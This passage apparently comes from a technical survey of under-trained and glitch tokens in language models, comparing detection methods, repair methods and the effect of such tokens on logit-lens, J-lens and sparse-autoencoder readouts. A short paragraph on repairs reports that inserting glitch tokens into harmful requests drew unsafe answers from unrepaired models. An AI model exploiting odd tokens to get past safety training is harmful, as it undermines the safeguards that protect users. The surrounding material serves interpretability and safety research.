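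The model could repeat the other 818 candidates, although their input rows are among the shortest in the vocabulary. Some are probably ordinary rare tokens that made the list only because the cutoff is a fixed 2%. But repeating a token is weak evidence that its vector is well fitted, because copying requires little more than telling the token apart from others. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that tokens that pass can still cause errors in other uses. Their confirmed tokens are the severe cases, and tokens they don't count could still distort a readout or a steering vector.

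### Counts across models

The confirmed counts vary a great deal, even between models with similar vocabularies:

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates | Confirmed | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 999 | 49 | 5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
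| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |

Qwen1.5's total is almost certainly too low, because 83% of the candidates fail and the failures are unlikely to stop exactly at the 2% cutoff. Alibaba built this vocabulary by extending OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, and the additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that are valid but never appear in normal text.

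The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, so the tokenizer can't be the reason the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens. Cohere's models show the same pattern, with 306 confirmed tokens in Command R and 75 in the larger Command R+. In Llama 2, however, the larger model has more, with 32 in the 70B version and 20 in the 7B.

Jamba's count of six confirmed tokens is also hard to compare with the counts for other models. Jamba often gives its most likely token a probability unusually close to 1, so a 1% threshold is not the same test for it as for other models. Land and Bartolo think these high probabilities may be an effect of Jamba's unusual architecture.

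Only the behavioural half of the method is possible for closed models. Land and Bartolo took suspicious strings from open models with the same tokenizer and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reformat a Python list of these "passwords" without altering them. Every OpenAI model before GPT-4o failed on many of the strings. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitch tokens in the newer GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

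### Twenty or 6,425

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's chat version by asking the model once to repeat it. The model failed on 6,425 of them, a fifth of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens for Llama 2 7B. The tests cover different tokens, use different prompts, and define failure differently.

Differences in coverage probably explain only a little of the gap between the counts. Land and Bartolo tested only 639 candidates, so their count could not have reached 6,425. But extending the test from 2% of OLMo's vocabulary to nearly all of it raised the count only from 175 to 191. If Llama 2 behaves similarly, a full test would have added a handful of tokens.

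The wording of the request matters more. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, asked the same chat model a similar question, but started its answer with "Here is the repeated string:". They first removed 229 special, undecodable or unreachable tokens. The model failed on 4,743 of the remaining 31,771. Even if all 229 removed tokens had failed the earlier test, over 1,400 others must have gone from failing to passing, most likely because the prompt changed. Land and Bartolo's prompts help the model even more by including up to 19 examples of the right answer.

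The last difference is the standard for success. Zhang and colleagues require the model to return the exact token, while Land and Bartolo require only that the token gets a probability of at least 1% somewhere. Suppose the tested token is " token", with a leading space, and the model gives it a probability of 30% but gives "token", without the space, 60%. The tested token fails Zhang and colleagues' test but passes Land and Bartolo's. Land and Bartolo report that models often drop the leading space, even for normal tokens.

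*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard between these two, counting a token as a glitch token if it fails to be the model's top choice in all three repetition prompts. The paper tested 2,000 tokens from Llama 2's chat version, chosen by a search for tokens that make the model uncertain, and 532 failed.

| Study of Llama 2 7B | Tokens tested | What counts as a failure | Failures |
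|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | 639 | Probability below 1% in all three repetitive prompts | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2,000 | Not the top choice in any of three prompts | 532 |
| Fan and colleagues | 31,771 | Wrong answer after a prewritten beginning | 4,743 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32,000 | Wrong answer to a single question | 6,425 |

The larger counts must include many well-trained tokens. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. One of their examples is "wurden", a common German verb form. Llama 2 13B knows the word but miscopied it as "werden", another form of the same verb.

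Their frequency figures are stronger evidence. In three popular instruction and chat datasets, the glitch tokens of seven models made up 2.1% to 3.4% of the text on average. For Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned Llama model, the share in one dataset was 6.7%. Tokens that common in ordinary text are very unlikely to have been missed in training.

All 6,425 failures matter to a company that wants its chatbot to copy product codes correctly, but the strict count and the ranking that produced it are more useful for identifying badly fitted vectors.

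### Searching by cluster, activation and uncertainty

Prompting a model with every token in its vocabulary is slow, so several groups have looked for faster ways to find under-trained tokens. Their results are limited by the quality of the test they use to decide whether a model fails on a token.

Li and colleagues' method, GlitchHunter, relies on their observation that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the resulting graph into clusters, and tests which clusters contain glitch tokens. It then builds a new graph from those clusters alone and repeats the process until nothing changes. This took 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than testing every token. Up to 99.44% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens (precision), and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens on average (recall).

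GlitchProber detects glitch tokens from the model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues label a small sample of tokens with their repetition test and record the model's attention patterns and the activations of its MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. They compress these recordings and train a classifier on them to distinguish glitch tokens from normal ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.86 on five models.

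In Llama 2, the difference between the groups was largest in the later layers. Zhang and colleagues think the network amplifies a small initial disturbance. But the later layers also prepare the output, so part of the difference may reflect that the model is about to give a wrong answer. A classifier trained on such differences detects failures whether or not a poorly trained embedding caused them.

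The search in GlitchMiner looks for tokens that leave the model uncertain when it has to repeat them. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid t)\,\log p(v \mid t),$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. (In this formula, $v$ is any token in the vocabulary.) Starting from one token, the search considers its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space and uses a gradient to estimate their entropy. It then tests the eight most promising ones and continues from whichever has the highest actual entropy.

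Wu and colleagues compared this entropy search with GlitchHunter and with a ranking by row length, which they attribute to Land and Bartolo. With 2,000 tokens to test in each of ten models, the entropy search found 980 glitch tokens on average, the length ranking 886 and GlitchHunter 83. GlitchHunter may have done poorly partly because the comparison used a stricter definition of a glitch token, since many tokens that fail a spelling or counting test would pass the test used here.

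The results for the length ranking are the most useful part of the comparison, because they show how much a short row says about behaviour:

| Model | Failures among the 1,000 top-ranked tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 678 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 664 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 110 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 |

In Qwen2.5, the 1,000 tokens with the shortest rows all fail. In Llama 2, nine out of ten such tokens pass at least one of the prompts. Llama 2 has only 32,000 tokens, so its 1,000 shortest rows extend much further into the ordinary vocabulary. The Gemma figure needs some caution because Gemma ties its weights. Land and Bartolo rank tokens in tied models by cosine distance, but Wu and colleagues describe the method only as a search for short rows.

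### A score from singular values

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Hisashi Miyashita proposes a score that needs only the output matrix and no prompts. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as

$$U = P\,\Sigma\,Q^{\top}.$$

The columns $q_k$ of $Q$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the rows of $U$ extend along them. The singular value $\sigma_k$ gives that strength, and $P_{ik}$ gives token $i$'s share in it. The score of token $i$ is

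$$\mathrm{WPS}_i = \sum_k \sigma_k\,|P_{ik}|,$$

short for weighted projection score. Miyashita describes it as a measure of how strongly a token takes part in the dominant directions, and treats low-scoring tokens as likely glitch tokens.

The score turns out to be a measure of length. The product $\sigma_k P_{ik}$ is just the coordinate of $u_i$ along $q_k$, so

$$\mathrm{WPS}_i = \sum_k |u_i \cdot q_k|, \qquad \lVert u_i \rVert \le \mathrm{WPS}_i \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert u_i \rVert,$$

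where $d$ is the number of entries in a row. For two rows of equal length, the score is lower for the one that is concentrated in fewer directions. A low score therefore means that the output row is short, or that it lies along only a few of the directions $q_k$, or both.

Miyashita flags every token that scores more than two standard deviations below the average:

| Model | Average score | Cutoff | Tokens flagged |
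|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.95 | 4.07 | 9,819 (4.88%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.58 | 43.93 | 5,543 (2.17%) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.23 | 18.62 | 5,885 (3.87%) |

These totals aren't reliable counts of under-trained tokens, because the rule would flag about 2.3% of the vocabulary even if every token were well trained and the scores were normally distributed. That is slightly more than it flags in Gemma. Miyashita didn't check the flagged tokens against a behavioural test, so the rule's precision and recall are unknown.

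The very lowest scores are more convincing. In GPT-OSS-120B they belong to reserved slots at the end of the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5, many tokens share almost exactly the same minimum of 3.01, about a tenth of the average. They include several very common Thai words, such as those for "that" and "have", although Qwen's training data very likely contained some Thai. The tokenizer may never produce these tokens from ordinary text, and the encode-decode check would show whether it does.

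A search for low scores can also miss under-trained tokens. Words with the long s (ſ) of old printed books dominate the strongest direction in Gemma 2 2B's output matrix, and the rows of the 20 leading tokens have an average pairwise cosine of 0.88. Land and Bartolo had found many tokens with this letter among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, whose vocabulary has the same size. The common direction $v$ would make the rows of under-trained tokens point the same way, so the cluster may well be a sign of too little historical text, rather than the large amount Miyashita concludes Google used. If so, these tokens are under-trained but may not score low, because they lie along the strongest direction in the matrix.

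### Short and long rows in newer models

The tokens of GPT-OSS, the open-weight model family that OpenAI released in 2025, illustrate why one indicator isn't enough. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, plotted the lengths of GPT-OSS's input rows. About 936 rows form a separate group with lengths around 2, far shorter than the rest. Apart from one strange byte sequence, they belong to reserved slots and single bytes, including bytes that never occur in valid text.

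Finke attributes the short length of these rows to weight decay. That is possible, but a length of 2 is far above the tiny values that decay produced in OLMoE. A row of that length with 2,880 entries has a typical entry of about 0.037, which is a plausible initial value. The rows may have kept their initial values while the others grew, as in OLMo 2.

The vocabulary also contains a lot of Chinese spam, mainly phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke found that many of these tokens have unusually long input rows, but in Miyashita's analysis, tokens of the same kind score only about 0.87 on the output side, close to the reserved slots at 0.63 and far below the average of 9.95. A search for short input rows would therefore miss many of these tokens, while a search of the output matrix would find them.

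This is only possible if the model keeps separate input and output matrices, which a commenter on Finke's post had questioned. The row lengths for the reserved slots confirm that the matrices are separate. Their input rows have a length of about 2, while their output rows have a length of at most about 0.63, since a row can't be longer than its weighted projection score.

An input row gets a gradient only when its token occurs, so the long rows suggest that the spam tokens were rare in training but not absent. The models' behaviour supports this. Finke asked GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, about the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest input rows in GPT-OSS. It translated some correctly and failed on many others. The models more often recognized tokens that had more GitHub search results, with a rank correlation of 0.448. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied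 with a Malayalam word for "people". The answer is wrong but close in meaning, so the model had evidently learned something about the token.

It remains unclear why these rows are longer than those of ordinary tokens, whereas Nakatsuka and Kubo found that rare tokens had shorter rows in their small networks.

For the newest Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models there are behavioural counts but no published row lengths to go with them. Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models and report failures on repetition separately from failures on any of their three tasks:

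| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails repetition, spelling or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 22,026 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 | 20,426 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 20,444 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 17,377 | 31,040 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 29,451 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 36,045 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 | 48,287 |

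Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. That is about a twentieth of the number of repetition failures Tang and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues require a byte-for-byte match, so even a missing leading space counts as a failure. Their repetition failure counts for the other models probably overstate the number of severely under-trained tokens by a similarly large factor.

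The full set of tasks is also harder for smaller models. Gemma 4 E4B fails on a third more tokens than the 31B version, but on only 8% more when the only task is to repeat the token. Most of the gap therefore comes from spelling and counting letters.

What is known about row lengths in these families comes mostly from their predecessors:

| Family | Odd tokens | Their rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Reserved slots, unused bytes | Short input rows, very low output scores |
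| GPT-OSS | Chinese spam | Long input rows, very low output scores |
| Qwen2.5 | Repetition failures; reserved slots and some Thai words | Short input rows in the 7B model; very low output scores in the 1.5B model |
| Gemma 2 | Repetition failures | Often short, if the ranking in the comparison used length |
| DeepSeek | Repetition failures | Not measured |

The larger DeepSeek models have odd tokens too. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3-0324 to repeat "Azalera", it returned "saysay", and for "ennettuna" it returned "abcabcabcabc". DeepSeek publishes its weights and keeps the input and output embeddings in separate matrices, so measuring the input rows of these tokens would be easy.

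### Repairs as a test of the cause

If a bad vector makes a token fail, replacing the vector should help. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlitchQuiz, the set of repetition, spelling and length tests behind the counts above, and GlitchEdit, which tries to repair failing tokens without training. GlitchEdit blends a failing token's embedding with those of up to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions, and keeps the original if no blend passes the tests.

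*GlitchPatch*, a later paper by the same lead authors, applied GlitchEdit to ten models and fixed 58% of glitch tokens on average, with a range from 51% to 66%. This is decent evidence that the input vector contributes to many of the failures, but the method tries many blends and some may pass by luck. In tied models, editing the embedding also changes the token's output row, so a success there doesn't isolate the effect of the input vector. The remaining 42% include tokens whose vectors may be fine, such as common words that the model can't spell.

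GlitchPatch itself replaces the glitch token with a sequence of shorter tokens that spell the same text, without changing any vectors. This had a higher success rate, fixing 85% of the failures, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because shorter tokens are easier to spell and count even if the original token was well trained.

The safety results depend heavily on the setup. In the first study, GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87%. In the second study, Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the unrepaired models gave unsafe answers to only 23.4% of them.

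## Reading hidden states through the vocabulary

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens. It decoded GPT-2's intermediate hidden states as though they had come out of the last layer, and the resulting tokens made sense. The method has stayed popular partly because it needs no training.

Training fits $U$ only to states from the last layer, and ensures that unused tokens get low scores for those states. Unused tokens may still get high scores for intermediate states, or for the other vectors that researchers now multiply by $U$.

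### When a long row beats a better match

A lens score has the same form as a logit, $z_i = \lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos(u_i, h)$, where $h$ is the normalized state. Take a model with two dimensions, a state $h = (1, 0)$ and three tokens:

| Token | Row $u_i$ | Length | Cosine with $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rare, long row | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
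| Rare, short row | (0.09, 0.0436) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The logits rank the three tokens in the reverse order of how closely their rows align with the hidden state, with the long row first and the short row last. At the last layer, this ranking matches the model's output because the model computes its logits the same way, and it would give the long row's token about 65% of the probability. However, it is a mistake to read the top token as the concept that the state resembles most.

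A short row can also rank first when the other scores are negative. With $h = (-1, 0)$ the scores become −0.8, −1.8 and −0.09, and the short row has the highest. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a logit of zero is high when the others are negative. If a model gave most tokens strongly negative logits, a row of length zero would top every list. In the last layer, training would push such a token down at every position until it no longer ranked first. Training never computes logits from intermediate states, so it corrects the rankings they produce only to the extent that they resemble final states.

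### How unused tokens can rise together

A row's odd length affects only its own token, but the common direction $v$ can affect hundreds of tokens. Land and Bartolo suggest that models suppress unused tokens with a constant component of the residual stream that points against $v$. As an example with invented numbers, if $v$ has length 1, every unused row is about $2v$, and ordinary final states have $h \cdot v = -5$, then every unused token gets a logit of about −10 and stays far from the top of the lens's list.

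Researchers also apply the lens to *differences* between states, for example to find out what changed between two prompts. Let $d = h_a - h_b$, where $h_a \cdot v = -4.75$ and $h_b \cdot v = -5.25$. Unused tokens score −9.5 on one state and −10.5 on the other, which is hopeless in both cases. But the suppressing component is in both states and nearly cancels, so $d \cdot v = 0.5$ and

$$u_i \cdot d \approx 2v \cdot d = +1$$

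for all unused tokens at once.

Whether a score of +1 puts unused tokens at the top of the list depends on how high ordinary tokens score. Suppose $d$ has no clear relation to any ordinary token, and the scores of 50,000 ordinary tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of these will be about 0.85 by chance, so unused tokens fill the top of the list. If $d$ represents a concept whose token scores 3, that token still ranks first, and the unused tokens rank just below it. If $d \cdot v = -0.5$, the unused tokens fall to the bottom of the list instead.

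The position of the unused tokens shows only that one state suppresses them slightly less than the other. This is a single fact about $d$, but a reader who sees ten strange tokens may look for a separate meaning in each.

Whole intermediate states could have the same problem if the model adds the suppressing component only in its last few layers. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the sign flip, and how often either case occurs is unknown. An easy test on an open model would be to compute the reserved slots' scores on a few thousand difference vectors and check whether the scores rise and fall together.

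The post *LLMs appear to universally learn a feature in their embeddings* gives some indirect support for a shared direction. It argues that a direction in the embeddings of many models tracks how often a token appeared in training. A commenter asked whether models really learn this, or whether rare tokens simply stay near their starting values and lack every other feature. The push from the loss partly answers this objection for output rows, because rows that had stayed at their random starting points wouldn't agree on a direction.

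### Row lengths in GPT-2

The best measurements of row length in a lens-like tool come from *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), a study that aimed to label the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with tokens. Attention heads are the parallel units that move information between positions. Each head reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so the researchers projected every row of $U$ onto such a subspace and listed the tokens with the longest projections.

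With unmodified rows, this mostly finds tokens whose rows are already long. The rank correlation between a row's length and the length of its projection was 0.73, averaged over all heads, so the same tokens would tend to top the lists of very different heads.

Many of these long rows belong to improbable tokens. GPT-2's final normalization ends by adding a fixed vector $\beta$, so each token's logit includes a term $u_i \cdot \beta$ that is the same for every prompt. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this term is more negative for longer rows, which makes their tokens less likely in every context. They also marked the 141 GPT-2 glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins listed in 2023, many of which never occur in a nine-billion-token sample of web text. Many of the glitch tokens have long rows, though some have short ones.

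The link between length and constant is partly built into the formula. Since

$$u_i \cdot \beta = \lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert \beta \rVert \cos(u_i, \beta)$$

and the average cosine is −0.225, a longer row tends to get a more negative constant even if its angle is quite ordinary. Yamagiwa and colleagues' own check points the same way. When they scaled all rows to length 1, the new constants were almost uncorrelated with the old ones. So most of the variation in this penalty comes from length, and long rows seem to be one of the ways GPT-2 keeps improbable tokens improbable.

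An ordinary logit lens applies the final normalization, including $\beta$, so it still penalizes the long rows of rare tokens. A tool that multiplies a vector directly by $U$ omits $\beta$, which removes the penalty but leaves the rows just as long.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tried four ways of preparing the rows:

| Preparation of the rows | Average rank correlation between row length and projected length |
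|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Subtract the mean row | 0.61 |
| Scale to length 1 | −0.39 |
| Subtract the mean row, then scale | −0.15 |

They chose the last option. Scaling alone removes the advantage of long rows, but it also destroys the relation to the original constants, because the rows share a large component. Their average cosine with the mean row is 0.518, and the mean row points partly away from $\beta$ (cosine −0.431). Subtracting the mean before scaling preserves most of the relation.

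The long row in the three-token example is therefore realistic for GPT-2, but it may not be for other models. In GPT-OSS, for instance, the output rows of reserved slots are very short.

### Odd strings in the token lists of features

Researchers also read individual *features* through the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to approximate a hidden state as

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k,$$

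where $b$ is fixed and only a few of the coefficients $a_k$ are nonzero for any given state. Each direction $d_k$ is a feature, and ideally it represents one concept. Since $b$ can absorb what all states have in common, the features mostly describe deviations from it. They therefore resemble the difference vectors in the sign-flip derivation.

To see which tokens a feature promotes, researchers compute $U d_k$ and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* reports that the scores usually form a bell curve with some outliers, which are often related words. For one typical feature, the highest-scoring tokens suggest statistics. The lowest-scoring tokens make no obvious sense, which the post describes as common.

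Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, used SAE features to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. They printed the token lists for six features of Gemma 2 9B, taken from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Both ends of each list are below, sorted by the highest score:

| Feature | Highest-scoring token | Score | Lowest-scoring token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10184 | HTML tag for strong emphasis | 1.59 | MainAxisSize | −0.91 |
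| 11848 | analysis | 1.23 | HomeAsUpEnabled | −0.58 |
| 755 | TargetException | 0.56 | propOrder | −0.85 |
| 12993 | aristocratic | 0.53 | AndEndTag | −0.68 |
| 7089 | ContentAsync | 0.43 | ModelSerializer | −0.56 |
| 15445 | butterknife | 0.33 | disambiguazione | −0.95 |

The two features with high scores have clean positive lists. Almost everything at the top for feature 10184 is an HTML tag, and everything for 11848 is a form of "analysis" or "analyze". Odd strings appear in the positive lists of the four features whose best score is below 0.6. For feature 15445, "butterknife" (the name of a programming library) ranks just ahead of "Tell", "wait" and "told". This fits the account of competition above, in which odd tokens reach the top when no ordinary token scores high. All six negative lists are full of odd strings, even for features with an obvious meaning.

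The weak lists may also be the ones that mattered most to Zhang, Hu and Wan. They say their general-purpose features cover formatting marks, analytical phrases and common adjectives, which matches features 10184, 11848 and 12993. The other three are therefore probably the dialogue and plot features the researchers were looking for.

Some of these odd strings are probably under-trained tokens. The negative list for "analysis" contains "myſelf" and "poffible", and the one for "aristocratic" contains "greateſt", "beſt" and "pleafure". These are words with the long s, misread as f in some cases, like those in the probably under-trained cluster in Gemma 2 2B's output matrix. A shared direction would put several of them in the same negative list, as happens here.

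A shared direction would move all its tokens to the same end of a list, so it can't explain why feature 755 has strange strings at both ends. Long rows could, since they enlarge small matches, both positive and negative. Alternatively, the tokens may be reasonably well trained. Many are names from programming libraries or standard Wikipedia headings, which can be common in the training data but correct only in one narrow setting. Zhang, Hu and Wan don't discuss under-training, and the explanations are hard to separate without training counts or row lengths for these tokens.

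### Three lenses compared

The J-lens corrects for the different coordinates of earlier layers with the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right],$$

the derivative of the final state at position $t'$ with respect to the state of layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The average runs over all $t$, over every $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over a thousand short texts. The readout is

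$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h^{\ell})\big),$$

which reduces to the logit lens if $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Because the average includes later positions, a high-scoring token is one that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, though not necessarily next.

If $u_i$ is three times too long, so is the token's J-lens vector, $J_\ell^{\top} u_i$. If all unused rows are about $2v$, their J-lens vectors are all about $2 J_\ell^{\top} v$, so they also point the same way. Multiplying by $J_\ell^{\top}$ can weaken or strengthen the fault, and which happens in practice is an open question. For example, if the later layers tend to erase small changes along $v$, then $J_\ell^{\top} v$ is short and the unused tokens have little effect on the readout.

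The J-lens also leaves out anything that the later layers add regardless of the state. A full linear approximation of those layers would be $J_\ell h + c$, and the J-lens drops the constant $c$. If $c$ includes the component that suppresses unused tokens, the J-lens readout lacks that component, as the logit lens readout does.

The tuned lens is an older alternative that should handle this better. It fits a linear map and a constant vector for each layer so that the readout matches the model's actual output as closely as possible. The constant can learn to suppress unused tokens, since they never appear in the output. However, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a drawback of this kind of fitting. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant, which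 is the same for every input.

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that was neither in the text nor the answer itself, and the researchers checked how high each lens ranked that concept. For a question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model and mostly misses the intermediate steps.

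| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map to the last layer | None | Fitted to match the output | Average derivative |
| Finding intermediate concepts | Second | Third | First on all six sets |
| Predicting the next token | Second through most layers | First | Third |

The J-lens had only a modest lead over the logit lens on two of the six sets. Removing or swapping its directions inside the model also had larger effects than doing the same with those of the other lenses. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions the J-lens finds, at least for ordinary words. The test concepts were all known single-token words, so the comparison doesn't show how often a strange token appears near the top for no good reason.

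In the paper, including the model's last layer in the calculation of $J_\ell$ sometimes added noisy artifacts to the readouts, so for Sonnet 4.5 the researchers stopped one layer earlier. They suspect that the last layer mainly adjusts next-token probabilities. They don't identify the artifacts as rare tokens.

A token that keeps turning up in readouts doesn't necessarily have a faulty unembedding in $U$. To cover words that span several tokens, the researchers built a "template lens" from the average states just before each of about 12,700 common words. This lens doesn't use $U$, and its vocabulary contains no junk. Even so, a small set of words ranked high on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and the researchers filtered those words out.

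### Most features have no token of their own

In the same paper, the researchers measured how many SAE features a vocabulary readout can describe. For each feature, they computed the J-lens scores of all tokens and the excess kurtosis of those scores, $\kappa$, which is high when a few scores are far from the rest. A feature for numerical limits has $\kappa = 20.9$, and its top tokens include "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím". A feature for the variable in a loop that counts down has $\kappa = 0.3$, and its top tokens are unrelated to its apparent meaning.

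Most features are of the second kind. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, the share above the researchers' threshold peaks at about 15%. Features below the threshold have no correct set of tokens to list, so tokens with unusual vectors get onto their lists most easily.

The low values of $\kappa$ also give a rough idea of how much the lengths of Claude's J-lens vectors vary. Suppose a feature has no real relation to any token, so that each score is the vector's length $s$ times a random, normally distributed match. Then

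$$\kappa = 3\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s^2)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2}.$$

If 1% of the vectors were three times as long as the others, $\kappa$ would be about 1.6 for an unrelated feature. The paper's examples of such features have values from 0.3 to 0.5. If the researchers used raw inner products, these values suggest that Claude has no large group of very long J-lens vectors in the layers concerned. However, a few dozen such vectors would be enough to fill a top-ten list and would hardly affect $\kappa$.

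### The J-lens on GPT-2

An independent attempt to reproduce the advantage of the J-lens on GPT-2 failed. The main test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's top next-token prediction on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the J-lens was ahead by a rank of 220 to 221. In checks of the code, setting $J_\ell$ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives agreed with direct measurements to within one part in a million.

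This is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it sounds, because Anthropic's researchers also found it the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they attribute to its purpose. A second test is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, even though its average explicitly includes later positions. Still, neither test measures whether a lens can find an unspoken intermediate step. Refitting on 150 texts instead of the original 30 changed little.

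In an outside commentary published by Anthropic, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reproduces some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model. The J-lens may work less well on small, old models, or GPT-2 may be unusually well suited to the logit lens.

For the question of token vectors, the most useful part of the GPT-2 experiment is a side result. Both lenses add the same constant to each token's logit, presumably the $u_i \cdot \beta$ that Yamagiwa and colleagues studied. Its correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.656. Subtracting it had a large effect on the ranks at the first layer tested:

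| Typical rank of the correct token among 50,257 | With the constant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| J-lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

Much of the apparent success of both lenses at this depth therefore came from favouring common tokens on every prompt. Without the constant, the J-lens did worse than a random ordering, which would put the correct token at about 25,000. It ranked about four fifths of the vocabulary above the correct token. Correct next tokens are usually common, so the lens must have ranked many rarer tokens too high, as we would expect if rare tokens with long rows had lost their penalty. But the experiment didn't record which tokens ranked highest, so a general mismatch between $J_\ell$ and the early layers could also explain the result.

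Another variant shows that rank scores can be misleading. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries of $J_\ell$, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine fillers, such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged mainly to two dimensions in which GPT-2's states are known to have extreme values.

### Are frequent tokens the bigger problem?

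The GPT-2 results suggest instead that common tokens distort readouts more than rare ones do. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) conducted the most thorough study of which tokens dominate a model's predictions, *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. They gave five models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, 50,000 text snippets from each of three collections and recorded the ten most likely next tokens for each snippet. They counted a token as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 of these lists.

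Every model had hubs, with at least one token appearing in more than 10,000 of the 50,000 lists. The biggest hubs were line breaks, commas, full stops and words like "the" and "and". Among hubs, the rank correlation between a token's number of appearances and its frequency in the text collection was at least 0.63. No rare token was among the biggest hubs of any model, which suggests that training suppresses such tokens effectively at the last layer.

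Nielsen and colleagues argue that these hubs are harmless, which is convincing for prediction. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time on one collection, compared with 28% for other tokens. The hubs also tend to be tokens that are common in the text. Pythia's hub counts on a mixed collection had a correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies in that collection, but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books.

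The top token at an intermediate layer can be a good prediction but an unhelpful readout. A comma, for example, may be a sensible guess about the next token but give no hint of the topic the model is processing. The rival view, that frequent tokens take up far more of the list than under-trained ones, is therefore probably right for whole states in the later layers. Frequent tokens are also less likely to mislead, since few readers would take a comma for a hidden thought.

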